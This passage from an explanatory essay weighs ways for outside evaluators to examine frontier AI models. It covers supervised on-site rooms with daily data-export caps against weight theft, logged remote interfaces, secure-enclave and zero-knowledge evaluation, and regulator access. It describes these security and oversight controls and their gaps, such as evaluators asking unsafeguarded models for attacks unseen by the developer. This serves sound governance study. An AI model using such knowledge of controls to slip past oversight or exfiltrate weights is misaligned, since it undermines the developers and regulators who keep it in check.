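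The developer can also limit how much data leaves the room. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte may leave each day, copying them out would take almost three years. But the limit also stops the evaluators from taking their raw evidence with them. If a model produces 8,000 numbers at each of 100 internal stages for every word, and each number takes two bytes, recording them all takes 1.6 megabytes per word. Records for 500 loan applications of 1,000 words each would fill 800 gigabytes. The evaluators would have to analyse these records on the premises and leave with their conclusions and a few examples. A second organisation would also need to be let in to check the work.

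On-site review also requires the developer's staff to supervise visitors and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. With these measures, a developer could manage three resident teams but would struggle with three hundred.

**A controlled interface** lets evaluators work remotely. They send an instruction, such as "measure this direction in the model's internal activity on these 500 applications", and the developer's servers return the measurements without releasing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think this can make quite deep access safe if the developer also limits each account to what the evaluator needs, closes it on an agreed date and records what the evaluator does.

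Those records protect the developer but weaken the test, because they reveal the evaluator's questions, which the evaluator then can't confidently reuse. An interface also supports only the kinds of measurement its designers expected. A remote evaluator has to trust that the answers come from the right model. The evaluator could check this by comparing a large sample of them with answers from the public product, which Brundage and colleagues include among the methods of AAL-2. That check doesn't work for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

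**Mutual privacy** is an attempt to protect both sides. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, who argue that effective external evaluation requires it. The developer should not learn the evaluator's private tests, and the evaluator should not learn the developer's secrets. One way to achieve this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. An evaluation might run like this:

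1. The developer encrypts its model, and the evaluator encrypts 2,000 test questions.
2. Both agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may reveal, such as the number of failures.
3. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. Each side checks the statement before releasing the key to its own data.
4. The program decrypts the model and questions inside the enclave, runs the test and sends out only the agreed result.

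The software organisation OpenMined has tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial service. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must still be online at the same time, and that such methods need to become more efficient for large computations. Both sides must also trust the chip and its maker. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular computation took place while keeping its secret inputs hidden. A developer could use one to prove that a model produced a certain score, but such proofs are also hard to use reliably at this scale.

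A more basic limit is that evaluators can't learn much from a test if they can't read the model's answers. If the enclave reports 20 failures out of 2,000 answers, for example, they can't tell whether 15 of the failures came from one badly worded question. Revealing the answers would teach them more about the model, but some of the answers might be dangerous. Enclaves are therefore better suited to repeating an established test on a new version of a model than to investigating an incident, where evaluators don't yet know what to ask.

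Privacy for the evaluator also makes misuse harder to notice. An interface or enclave may protect the weights, but an evaluator could still ask a model without safeguards to write an attack on a hospital. The developer would normally watch for such requests, but under mutual privacy it can't see them. The program could filter dangerous answers before releasing them, but that might remove the evidence the evaluator needs. For the most dangerous capabilities, it seems safer to choose a few evaluators carefully and supervise them on site, even if the developer then learns some of their questions.

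### Who should be among the few

These methods may gradually let more people examine models in moderate depth. For example, a group of banks could run its disguised loan applications in an enclave without showing them to the developer. Studying unreleased models, safeguards and internal activity will remain limited to the few organisations that can afford the expertise and security. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, far more than an ordinary customer could spend on examining its supplier. Such work can help others only if its findings are shared.

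That leaves open whether one of the few examiners should be a regulator. Сизов reports that Anthropic has compared METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but not the legal position, because a bank doesn't choose its resident examiners and can't send them away. Brundage and colleagues generally prefer private auditors, but they think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

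Apart from the risk of leaks, a government with deep access might be tempted to use a dangerous model for its own purposes instead of just testing it. On-site work reduces both risks. If the regulator's staff used the same supervised rooms and devices as METR, they could repeat METR's tests and examine what METR had not, without the government needing a copy of the weights.
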